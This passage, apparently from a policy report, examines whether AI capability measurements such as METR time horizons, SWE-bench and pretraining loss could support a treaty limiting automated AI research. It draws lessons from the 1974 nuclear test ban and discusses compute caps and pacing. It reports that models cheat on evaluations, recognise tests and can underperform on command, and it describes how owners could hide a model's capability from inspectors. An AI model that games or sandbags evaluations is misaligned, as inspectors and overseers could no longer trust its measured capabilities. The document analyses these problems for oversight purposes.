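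This supports the view that writing most of the code is not enough to accelerate progress. It does not show that AI contributed nothing, because without AI the pace might have fallen as discoveries became harder. The 88% implies that about 12% of code changes needed no human help, but this is hard to compare with Anthropic's 26% because a code change and a piece of research are different units.

A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind gave a different impression, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains in an interview reported by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI's contribution may have grown by then, or he may have used the term loosely for AI that helps people with research. An interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but the October report was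 also the company's account of itself.

### What does OpenAI's pretraining data show?

OpenAI published a different kind of measurement in November. Before a language model learns to answer questions or use tools, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, a stage called pretraining. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. Loss can also be expressed as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of a coin toss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers use perplexity as a shared measure and base safety standards on it.

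He released results for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen in training. METR's analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), found a sharp break in the trend in February 2026. Until then, the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then, it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

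A faster fall in loss need not be caused by AI. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem, which let it apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing power within a few months. The measured rate of progress would then be too low for the slow period and too high for the catch-up. gw treats this as the default explanation. If it is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly, whereas an acceleration driven by AI should continue or increase, so the next few models will be a useful test.

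The measure itself may be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that GPT-4o divides text into pieces differently from GPT-4, and that the published scores may not correct for this. The sample of code is also small, and Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artifact of the measurement.

Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same objection to using loss alone as a limit. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in response to Pachocki. He considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast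 how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

Capability indices, which do reflect later training, have not shown the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note of December 5 about this discrepancy. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text while they work on a problem, which could keep an improvement in pretraining from showing up in the indices. For now, OpenAI has an acceleration factor of about seven by one measure, but the capability indices show no clear acceleration.

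## Are the measurements valid enough for a treaty?

Before acting on such conflicting results, governments would need to know what each one measures and how far to trust it. People who design exams and psychological tests have terms for these questions. A driving test is reliable if the same driver would get the same result on another day or from another examiner. It has construct validity if it measures driving skill rather than how well someone knows the streets around the test center. It has predictive validity if the drivers who pass have fewer accidents than those who fail.

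### Do the tests measure research ability?

For most benchmarks, the case for construct validity (that they measure what they are meant to measure) is weak. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks defined the ability they were meant to measure, but 48% of those definitions were open to dispute, so only roughly 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. About 53% of the benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

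The review covers articles from 2024 and earlier, so it includes few of the agent benchmarks that matter most for automated research. Its judgments are also partly subjective, since pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 articles agreed only moderately. METR's time-horizon suite is better than the average benchmark in the review, because METR times human experts and publishes confidence intervals. But researchers have no agreed definition of AI research ability either, and the existing tests cover coding much better than choosing what to study.

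METR also points out that if a program can grade a task, a developer can train models on similar tasks, and AI companies do this extensively. To avoid overstating a model's real-world ability, test designers would have to make their tasks more realistic than the companies' training tasks, which is hard. METR's tasks also require no knowledge of a particular project, unlike much of the work inside a laboratory. And a score in one field may mean little in another. In a follow-up study, METR found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. At that ratio, a 12-hour horizon for software would correspond to one of 7 to 18 minutes for visual computer use.

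Researchers can also check construct validity by comparing tests. Two tests of reasoning should rank models in a similar order, and a test of reasoning should agree less well with a test of knowledge. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings on tests of different capabilities often agreed about as closely as rankings on tests of the same capability. Sometimes tests with the same format agreed more closely than tests of the same concept. One popular test of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests.

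Part of the overlap may arise because the models ranged from very small to very large, and large models tend to do better at nearly everything. Desai and colleagues also left out tasks that take more than one exchange, so their results may not hold for agents. If they do, inspectors could find the strongest models with almost any good test, but a treaty that permits excellent programming assistants while restricting automated researchers would need a test that can tell them apart, and a research engineering benchmark might flag both.

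### Do scores predict useful work?

The clearest check of predictive validity comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent writes a fix, and a program runs tests to see whether it works. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the tests. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

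METR made that adjustment by mixing in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored on average 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. Some rejected fixes were badly written, while others broke other code or did not solve the problem.

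METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The result is therefore good evidence that a test score overstates what a model does when someone simply runs it, but poor evidence of what a determined owner could get it to do.

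Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found that tests written to check one particular change may reject other valid solutions, and that problem descriptions do not always match the tests. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where the tests rejected a valid fix for only one of 27 problems. Under a treaty, overly strict tests would cause false passes because they understate what a model can do, while overly lenient tests would cause false alarms.

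Similar problems occur outside software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, describes an "evaluation gap," meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be. It cites a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) collects 28 cases from education, healthcare and software engineering, and finds that high-scoring systems were often not reliably useful. These cases show that the gap exists in several fields, but not how common it is.

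The 2025 trial in which AI slowed down experienced developers is a more direct warning about research. According to METR, the best models of that time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified problems by themselves, and someone who knew only that score would not have predicted a slowdown.

METR also warns that doubling a model's time horizon does not double how much work a company can automate. A model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways. In an invented example, an engineer steps in ten times during a project, for half an hour each time. A better model needs help only five times, but each problem takes an hour to fix, so the engineer still spends five hours. To estimate research speed-up from a time horizon, METR would need detailed records of how people spend their time when they work with AI.

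A treaty would rely on an even longer chain of prediction, from a test score to a shift in the balance of power. No state has yet gained a decisive lead through automated AI research, so there are no past cases to check the prediction against. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate problem from verification. Even if inspectors prove that a model scores below the agreed limit, that limit might have little to do with the danger that worried the governments.

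### Would a second measurement agree?

When METR published its time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" in a quote published by the newsletter Understanding AI. Most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite. METR (2026) then examined how analysts' choices change the time-horizon estimate they get from the same test results. The table gives the effects of these choices for the strongest models at the time.

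| Change in the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Leave out tasks that are public | Opus 4.6 falls from 12.0 to 7.2 hours |
| Fit a different reasonable curve | Falls by up to 35% |
| Treat no task as longer than eight hours | Falls by 10–15% |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Perhaps falls by about 30%, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |

If a treaty set its limit at eight hours, Opus 4.6 would exceed it in METR's usual analysis but fall below it when METR left out the public tasks. The difference comes almost entirely from the handful of RE-Bench tasks. On three of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt, while its predecessor succeeded in half or fewer. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained the model on the public tasks, but a rival government would want more evidence than the company's word. METR thinks the scores are legitimate because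 the model also does very well on similar problems elsewhere.

The fitted curve can also lower a model's estimated horizon when its performance improves. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person only a few minutes. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, which raised the estimated success rate on hard ones. A government that disliked its result could use an example like this to dispute the measurement.

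Human working times add further noise. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by human experts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The factor is four when nobody completed the task under timed conditions and a researcher estimated its length. Expert judges may not be more consistent than automated scoring, since maintainers of SWE-bench projects rejected almost a third of the human fixes that their own projects had once accepted.

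METR finds that most reasonable analyses give a result inside its published confidence intervals, so the intervals describe the uncertainty fairly. However, they are too wide for a treaty that would allow a time horizon of 15 hours but prohibit one of 17.

### Why does a treaty need better evidence than a company?

A company can act on a mixture of imperfect evidence. After cheating made its time horizon measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable, METR still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but it relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information and that the evaluation should not be treated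 as robust formal oversight.

American and Chinese officials could hardly accept evidence about each other's models on those terms. Both governments would need to see enough of the process to believe the result, even when it went against them.

Outside reviewers also rely on honest answers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR gave Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions behind its assessment. Anthropic filled it in, and METR followed up in writing and in staff interviews. The exchange worked well, and Anthropic corrected many of the problems METR found in earlier drafts. But a government with a secret program would give equally reassuring answers to such a checklist.

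Errors also have different consequences under a treaty than in a company's own testing. A company that wrongly decides its model is dangerous might delay a product or add safeguards it did not need. Under a treaty, a false alarm could stop a state's legitimate project, expose its commercial secrets to inspectors, or give its rival an excuse for sabotage. A false pass could leave the other side defenseless against what the treaty was supposed to prevent. A company can choose to accept more false alarms to be cautious, but two rival states will each want that caution applied mainly to the other.

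Companies may also want their models to pass, because a failed test can delay sales. A state has a stronger motive if it believes the model could give it a decisive advantage, and it can order a laboratory's staff to keep quiet.

### A worked example

Suppose inspectors test 1,000 models, 10% of which exceed the treaty's capability limit. Their test detects 80% of those and correctly clears 90% of the rest.

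| Result | Models over the line | Models under the line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Pass | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 830 models that pass, 20 (2.4%) are over the line. Of the 170 alarms, 90 (53%) are false. The test correctly passes nine in ten harmless models, but it still produces this many false alarms because harmless models far outnumber those over the line.

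Now suppose that some owners conceal what their models can do, and detection falls from 80% to 30%. The test still clears 810 of the harmless models, whose owners have nothing to hide, but it now also passes 70 of the models over the line. Of the 880 models that pass, 8% are therefore over the line. Before the test, the chance that a given model was over the line was 10%, so a pass lowers it by only two percentage points. The share of alarms that are false also rises from 53% to 75%, because the test catches fewer of the models over the line.

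These figures depend heavily on what share of the tested models is over the line. If inspectors tested ordinary commercial models and only 1% were over the line, 93% of alarms would be false, even without concealment. If they tested only the largest projects and half were over the line, 11% of alarms would be false, but 18% of the models that passed would be over the line, or 44% with concealment.

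Nobody knows the real detection rate. To estimate it, testers need models that they already know to be above the threshold, and for fully automated AI research there may not be any yet. They could practice with a lower threshold that today's best models have clearly crossed, and check whether cheap, quick tests would have detected that. This would roughly show how often honest testers miss a capability, but not how often they would miss one that the model's owner was hiding.

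### How could a model over the line pass?

Even honest testers can pass a model that should fail if their elicitation is weak. In its 2025 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought it plausible that the model could reliably complete hour-long software tasks with very expensive scaffolding, such as a system that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts. METR did not consider this a danger, partly because the method would be impractical and hour-long tasks were far below the level of concern. For a later model close to a treaty line, however, the capability added by such scaffolding could decide the result, and a government might be willing to pay for it.

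Inspectors may also have much less computing power than the owner. Suppose a model finds a major improvement to a training method once in every 1,000 attempts on average, and a quick experiment can confirm whether the improvement is real. Inspectors who let it try ten times have a 1% chance of seeing a success, while an owner who runs it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. The inspectors would probably report that the model had failed, even though the owner could use it to find a better training method.

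A correct result can also become outdated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that improvements increasingly come after a model's initial training. A model that passed in January could exceed the treaty's limit by June without a new training run. Inspectors would have to retest it after every substantial change, and they would need a way to learn of those changes.

The model inspectors test may also differ from the one the owner uses. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an online connection to OpenAI's computers. There is no sign that OpenAI supplied the wrong model, but a tester in that position has to trust the company about which model it is testing. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than the ones they release. Baker and colleagues therefore say that rivals would have to verify two separate things about a declared model: that it is the model its owner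 says it is, and that the evaluation results are genuine.

Measurements may also be less valid because models often recognize tests and may behave differently in them. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time. AISI also found that models can sometimes underperform when prompted to, though CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that there was not yet evidence that they did so spontaneously.

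Finally, an owner might not declare a model at all. If inspectors see only half of the models that are over the line, a test that detects 80% of those finds 40% overall, and even a perfect test would find only 50%. States would have to account for the use of known data centers and search for hidden ones. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check on large-scale computing:

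- security features built into AI chips
- devices that monitor the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They think states could eventually verify compliance in these ways, but that evaders could probably get around the technical methods until much more research is done. Methods that depend on people are available sooner, though it is unclear how well they would work against a state that chose its staff for loyalty. All six are aimed at projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so smaller projects could escape notice.

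Better tests would mostly help with weak elicitation and limited computing power, but they would not help with a substituted model or a hidden data center.

### What can evaluations establish?

The best argument for evaluations is that a high score is hard to fake, since a model that cannot write a working training program will not write one just because its owner wants it to. A high score on a careful test is therefore good reason for inspectors to look more closely at a project. A low score is moderately reassuring when it comes from a cooperative laboratory, but it is weak evidence when it comes from a government that benefits from a low score.

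A model that successfully cheats on a test can look more capable than it is, which makes the measurement less valid. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested for cheating attempted to cheat at least some of the time, usually by taking a shortcut the rules did not allow. AISI therefore has people review its test records before it publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has affected those results. The review takes time, and AISI expects it to become harder as models improve.

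A treaty might make this problem easier to handle. A government whose model triggered an alarm would have a strong reason to search the records for cheating, leaked answers or faulty tasks. A high score that survived this search would be more trustworthy than one that only the testers had checked. But the government would have no similar reason to search for mistakes that made its model look weak.

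Trends are also steadier than single scores. METR considers the long-run growth in time horizons its most important result and gives much less weight to any one model's horizon. Its task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so moderate errors in estimating the time humans need for them have little effect on the trend's slope. If every estimated horizon were double the true value, the doubling time would not change. The trend would appear to reach a given threshold one doubling time early, or about four months at the pace since 2023, an error two states could plan around.

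But the trend's steadiness depends on the errors staying roughly the same across all task lengths. METR has timed people on few of its longest tasks. If it has systematically misjudged how long those tasks take, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. A trend is also least useful for detecting a project that departs from it. METR could reasonably assume that GPT-5.6 Sol was close to the trend because other evidence supported this. An inspector who assumed the same about a secret national project would be ruling out, without checking, the sudden leap that the treaty was meant to detect.

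Inspectors can reduce errors by combining several measures. In the earlier example without concealment, 10% of the models are over the line. The next table shows the results when inspectors add a second test that is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Share of passing models that are over the line | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
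| One test raises an alarm | 2.4% | 53% |
| Either of two tests raises an alarm | 0.5% | 64% |
| Both tests raise an alarm | 3.9% | 12% |

Adding a test lets inspectors reduce one kind of error, but each rule makes the other kind more common than it would be with a single test. Governments that feared a false pass would choose the second rule, and those that feared harassment by inspectors would choose the third.

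Real tests are unlikely to be fully independent. The overlap that Desai and colleagues found suggests that several capability benchmarks may partly repeat the same measurement. Concealment makes this worse. If it cuts the chance of detection to 30% on each of two independent tests, at least one will still detect a model over the line 51% of the time. But if the owner has handed over a weaker model, both tests will miss for the same reason, so the combined chance of detection stays at 30%.

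Evidence that does not depend on the submitted model would be more useful than another benchmark. For instance, records of computing use or interviews with researchers might reveal a project whose test scores looked harmless. If such a source independently detected half of the projects over the treaty's limit, the detection rate would rise from 30% to 65%.

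## How could a threshold be written despite uncertain measurement?

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with yields above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country could measure yields exactly. From 1976 both governments said they were observing the limit, but they argued about how to verify it until the treaty entered into force on December 11, 1990.

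### How the superpowers policed 150 kilotons

The 150-kiloton limit was a political choice. According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the director of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow. Secretary of State Kissinger then raised the offer because the secretary of defense insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the testing country could readily monitor all three levels, so 150 was probably chosen because it interfered least with American weapons programs.

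An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth. Seismologists measure their magnitude, *M*, and convert it into a yield in kilotons, *q*, with the formula

*M* = *A* + *B* log₁₀ *q* + bias correction.

They fit *A* and *B* to explosions of known yield, and the correction allows for differences in the rock. American analysts had relied heavily on tests in Nevada, where hot rock absorbs much of the energy. The cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site transmits it well, so Soviet tests looked bigger than they were. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, and the formula fitted to Nevada tests gave a yield of 300 kilotons. The values the United States used are classified, but if *B* were 0.75, overlooking a difference of 0.2 in magnitude would make a 150-kiloton test look like 277 kilotons.

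In 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, but so did about as many American tests when analysts used the same methods. Random error would produce this pattern even if both sides complied. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) blamed the accusations on a failure to account for geology. *Test ban compliance*, an article in Science, argued instead that remote seismic estimates were too inaccurate for effective verification.

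American officials often described the uncertainty as a factor of two, meaning that a test measured at 150 kilotons had a 95% chance of having a true yield between 75 and 300. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that newer seismic methods could reduce the factor to about 1.5, and that calibrating the Soviet site with explosions of known yield could reduce it to 1.3. A method called CORRTEX was equally accurate, but it required foreign staff at the test site to lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb and time how fast the shock wave crushed it.

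Repeated cheating is risky even when yield estimates can be off by a factor of two. Suppose that a country tests ten weapons at 200 kilotons, that the errors are random and independent, and that its rival protests only when an estimate exceeds 300 kilotons. Each test has a 13% chance of prompting a protest, so the chance of at least one protest over ten tests is 74%. But a country that tested ten times at exactly the 150-kiloton limit would also have a 22% chance of facing at least one protest.

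The two governments had prepared for such cases with an understanding known as the "whoops" clause, which FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* reproduces. Under the clause, one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation, though either side could ask for consultations. The treaty's protocol also provided for the two sides to exchange geological data and the yields of selected tests, but they did not do so until 1988 because neither had ratified the treaty.

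The dispute eased once the two sides measured explosions together. They ran joint experiments before ratification, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and the National Academies credit the two sides' cooperation with a shared understanding of how magnitude relates to yield. The final protocol provided for on-site inspection of any test with a planned yield above 35 kilotons and, above 50 kilotons, for measurements of the shock wave, the principle behind CORRTEX. Van der Vink and Paine doubt that measurement was ever the main obstacle and argue that opponents of further limits on testing exaggerated the uncertainty.

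### What carries over to AI?

The test ban suggests that governments can accept an imprecise instrument if they agree in advance on how to treat results close to the limit. On-site inspections also began at less than a quarter of the limit, so an inspection did not imply an accusation. An AI treaty could likewise start inspections well below the level it forbids.

American and Chinese testers could calibrate their methods by each evaluating the same open-weight model before either side submitted anything secret. If one team measured a time horizon of ten hours and the other measured five, the difference would have to come from their methods. Differences in scaffolding, for example, changed GPT-4o's score on Kaggle competitions tenfold.

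Other features of the test ban do not carry over to AI. A kiloton is a fixed amount of energy, while a benchmark score means less as developers train on similar tasks. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that there was no credible way to hide an explosion above 10 kilotons, but a model's owner can give inspectors a weaker version. Repeating the tests would not correct for this, because averaging reduces only random errors. The stakes were also lower in 1974. The United States tested larger weapons in the nearly two years before the limit took effect and assumed that the Soviets had done the same, so neither side expected the other to gain much from a small breach. Finally, the treaty took sixteen years to enter into force after it was signed, which is far too long for AI.

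### How do existing thresholds describe AI research?

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with the researchers' 2024 baseline. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognize this either from an agent that surpasses human research scientists or from a full generation of improvement taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

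Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also has two levels. AI reaches one when it has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the other when a model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. The company warns, in a passage quoted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, that misuse of such models could lead to the unsafe spread of other powerful models. Like Anthropic's threshold, both frameworks cover AI's ability to replace researchers and its effect on the speed of progress.

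The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI itself judges whether it has crossed its red line. Outside organizations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. METR's later work on GPT-5.6 Sol only partly fills this gap because OpenAI controlled the conditions. The essay proposes a more concrete red line based on the roughly two months that a good researcher needs to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

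Two months is about 340 hours of work, roughly 20 times the longest horizon that METR could reliably measure in spring 2026. Inspectors might also disagree about whether a system such as Google's ScientistTwo, which worked on problems taken from existing papers, had done all of the researcher's work.

American bills use broader language. The AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026, as quoted by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, would require developers to report an internal model that, "when unprompted", has shown it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. An agent that fixes a slow training program overnight might qualify. That breadth is tolerable because the bill would only require a report.

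A threshold needs much more precise wording if crossing it leads to a ban than if it leads to a report. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits, and a November 2026 article in Reason argued that this would criminalize today's AI. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that Transformer described in December 2026, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

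There are no agreed signals for when to monitor recursive self-improvement more closely, so the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, has started a project on the subject with an $875,000 grant. Its research director, Krystal Jackson, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

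Basing the threshold on how a model is configured is promising, because the same model can be used for routine work or in a self-improvement loop. Correcting an error in training software is routine if an engineer reviews the change. It is a self-improvement loop when a group of agents invents a training method, tests it, trains a successor with it and hands the next round to that successor, with nobody approving any step. An inspector could tell the two apart from records of who approved what, without judging how capable the model is. Intermediate cases are harder, such as a laboratory where one employee approves 500 changes a day without reading them, so a treaty would have to specify a minimum amount of real human review.

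### A single score or an early warning?

The simplest capability limit is a single score. A treaty might ban any model with a 50% time horizon above 160 hours, about a month of human work, on an agreed set of tasks. Both governments could understand the rule, but the result in every close case could depend on measurement error, and a developer could aim for just under the limit.

An early-warning line works better because inspectors start paying attention while there is still time to act. Where to set it depends on how fast models improve between inspections. If horizons double every *T* days, they grow by a factor of 2^(*d*/*T*) in *d* days. METR's data give a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023. IFP uses roughly seven months, which matches METR's older estimate of the trend since 2019. The table also includes a doubling time of 105 days and one about half the current estimate.

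| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 129 days | 1.6 times | 2.7 times | 7.1 times |
| 105 days | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 65 days | 2.6 times | 7.0 times | 49 times |

The warning line also has to allow for measurement error and for the time governments need to respond. If the forbidden horizon is *H*, the response takes *r* days and the true horizon may be *m* times the measured one, the warning line should be no higher than

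*W* = *H* / (*m* × 2^((*d* + *r*)/*T*)).

With *H* = 160 hours, *m* = 2, *r* = 30 days and *T* = 129 days, annual inspections require a warning line of about 10 hours, which Claude Opus 4.6 and the early Mythos Preview had already passed by spring 2026. Quarterly inspections would allow a line of 42 hours, but METR's tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. A treaty with these numbers would therefore either flag ordinary commercial products or need a much harder set of tasks.

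Capability often jumps when a new model arrives, so inspecting every new model before its developer uses it internally, and again after substantial further training, would help more than inspecting on a fixed schedule. Governments would still need to leave a margin for improvements in scaffolding between inspections.

### Several indicators

Inspectors could also watch several indicators and visit a laboratory when any of them crossed its threshold. IFP lists measurements that companies could disclose, including how often people review AI work, how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. A developer would find it harder to manipulate all of these than to lower one score.

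More indicators also mean more false alarms. With five independent indicators that each give a false alarm one time in ten, 41% of harmless projects would trigger at least one. A single alarm is therefore reasonable grounds for a visit but not for a shutdown. If the treaty restricted a project only after at least three indicators had crossed their thresholds, fewer than 1% of harmless projects would be restricted by mistake. In practice the indicators would not be fully independent, so the share restricted by mistake would be higher.

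### A limit on the rate of progress

A rate limit directly addresses the feared feedback loop. Governments would agree that no laboratory may improve its models faster than, say, twice an earlier pace, so they would not have to decide what level of ability is dangerous. The rule would still make sense after today's benchmarks had saturated.

But a rate comes from at least two measurements, and each has some error. Suppose a model's true time horizon grows by a factor of 2.7 in six months, and each measurement is accurate to within a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the measured growth could be anywhere from none to sevenfold. Testing the old and new models on the same tasks would cancel some of the error, so a treaty should require developers to keep their older models. Even then, as METR found at Anthropic, the measured growth would depend on how analysts judged the difficulty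 of the tasks.

Inspectors would also need the evidence that companies most want to hide. Anthropic kept much of this evidence out of METR's public report, and disclosure to a rival state is more worrying than disclosure to a rival company. A treaty would also change companies' incentives. Salvaggio points out that when the METR estimate was in the news, Anthropic was about to sell shares and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors may welcome fast progress, but a company under a rate limit would want its progress to look slow. It could do this by overstating the abilities of its older models or holding back its newest one.

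### Limiting computing power instead

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities, but they believe nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. They compare their thresholds to the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests. An earlier draft treaty, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), also limits training operations.

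| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Other training with more than 10^22 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Free |
| Clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

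Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a threshold at that size would affect few hobbyists. Running at half their peak speed in a low-precision format, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would take a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so training a banned model on an undeclared cluster would be impractical.

Before a training run that needs approval, the developer would submit its code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing at the facility, and the developer could use only training methods on an approved list.

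Operations are easier to count than abilities, but they become a less reliable measure of ability over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so a permitted run could match it after about 15 months. IFP thinks efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, which would shorten the wait to seven months. At the slower rate, keeping the same protection would mean cutting the limit of 16 chips to 5 after one year and to 2 after two years. A single discovery can also produce roughly two years of progress at that rate all at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by an estimated factor of 7.2.

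Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, which they regret but see no alternative to. They expect inspectors to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to watch the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. The treaty's technical body would also test models from the monitored range and could lower the limits if those models proved too capable. Capability tests would still be used, but one inaccurate score would do less damage because the ban would not depend on it.

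Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 operations by mid-2025, so the draft would stop almost all new work at the frontier instead of separating safe projects from threatening ones. Scher and colleagues accept this drawback because they fear that superintelligence would cause human extinction. A government that worried only about the balance of power would probably want a narrower rule.

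The draft also lets people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in November 2025 that once an AI can substantially automate AI research, a treaty must control how people run it as well as how they train new models. A year later, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, so a treaty that covered only training would now leave out more of the danger.

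### Conditional pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP considers the word "pacing" vague and proposes a conditional version. Experts would first specify which automated research activities pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff away from those activities. The company could instead use those chips and staff to serve customers, build new applications, make AI research safer, or make society more resilient.

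This form of pacing would slow research without stopping it. Under Greenblatt's formula, a company that halved both its research labor and its computing power for experiments would make progress half as fast. IFP stresses that paced progress could still be much faster than today's, and it does not argue that automation already justifies pacing.

A false alarm would cost a company much less under this plan than under a ban, since the company could still earn money from the chips it diverted, so governments could set a more cautious threshold. But IFP leaves the thresholds to future work by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, so inspectors would still have none to apply. The incentives may also be too weak for a state that thinks it is close to a decisive advantage. IFP also wants to extend the American lead, in the best case to more than two years, by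 tightening export controls and stopping Chinese companies from training on the output of American models. Chinese negotiators might take this as evidence that pacing was meant to keep them behind.

### Which inspection methods would each design need?

| Design | What inspectors must establish | Main methods |
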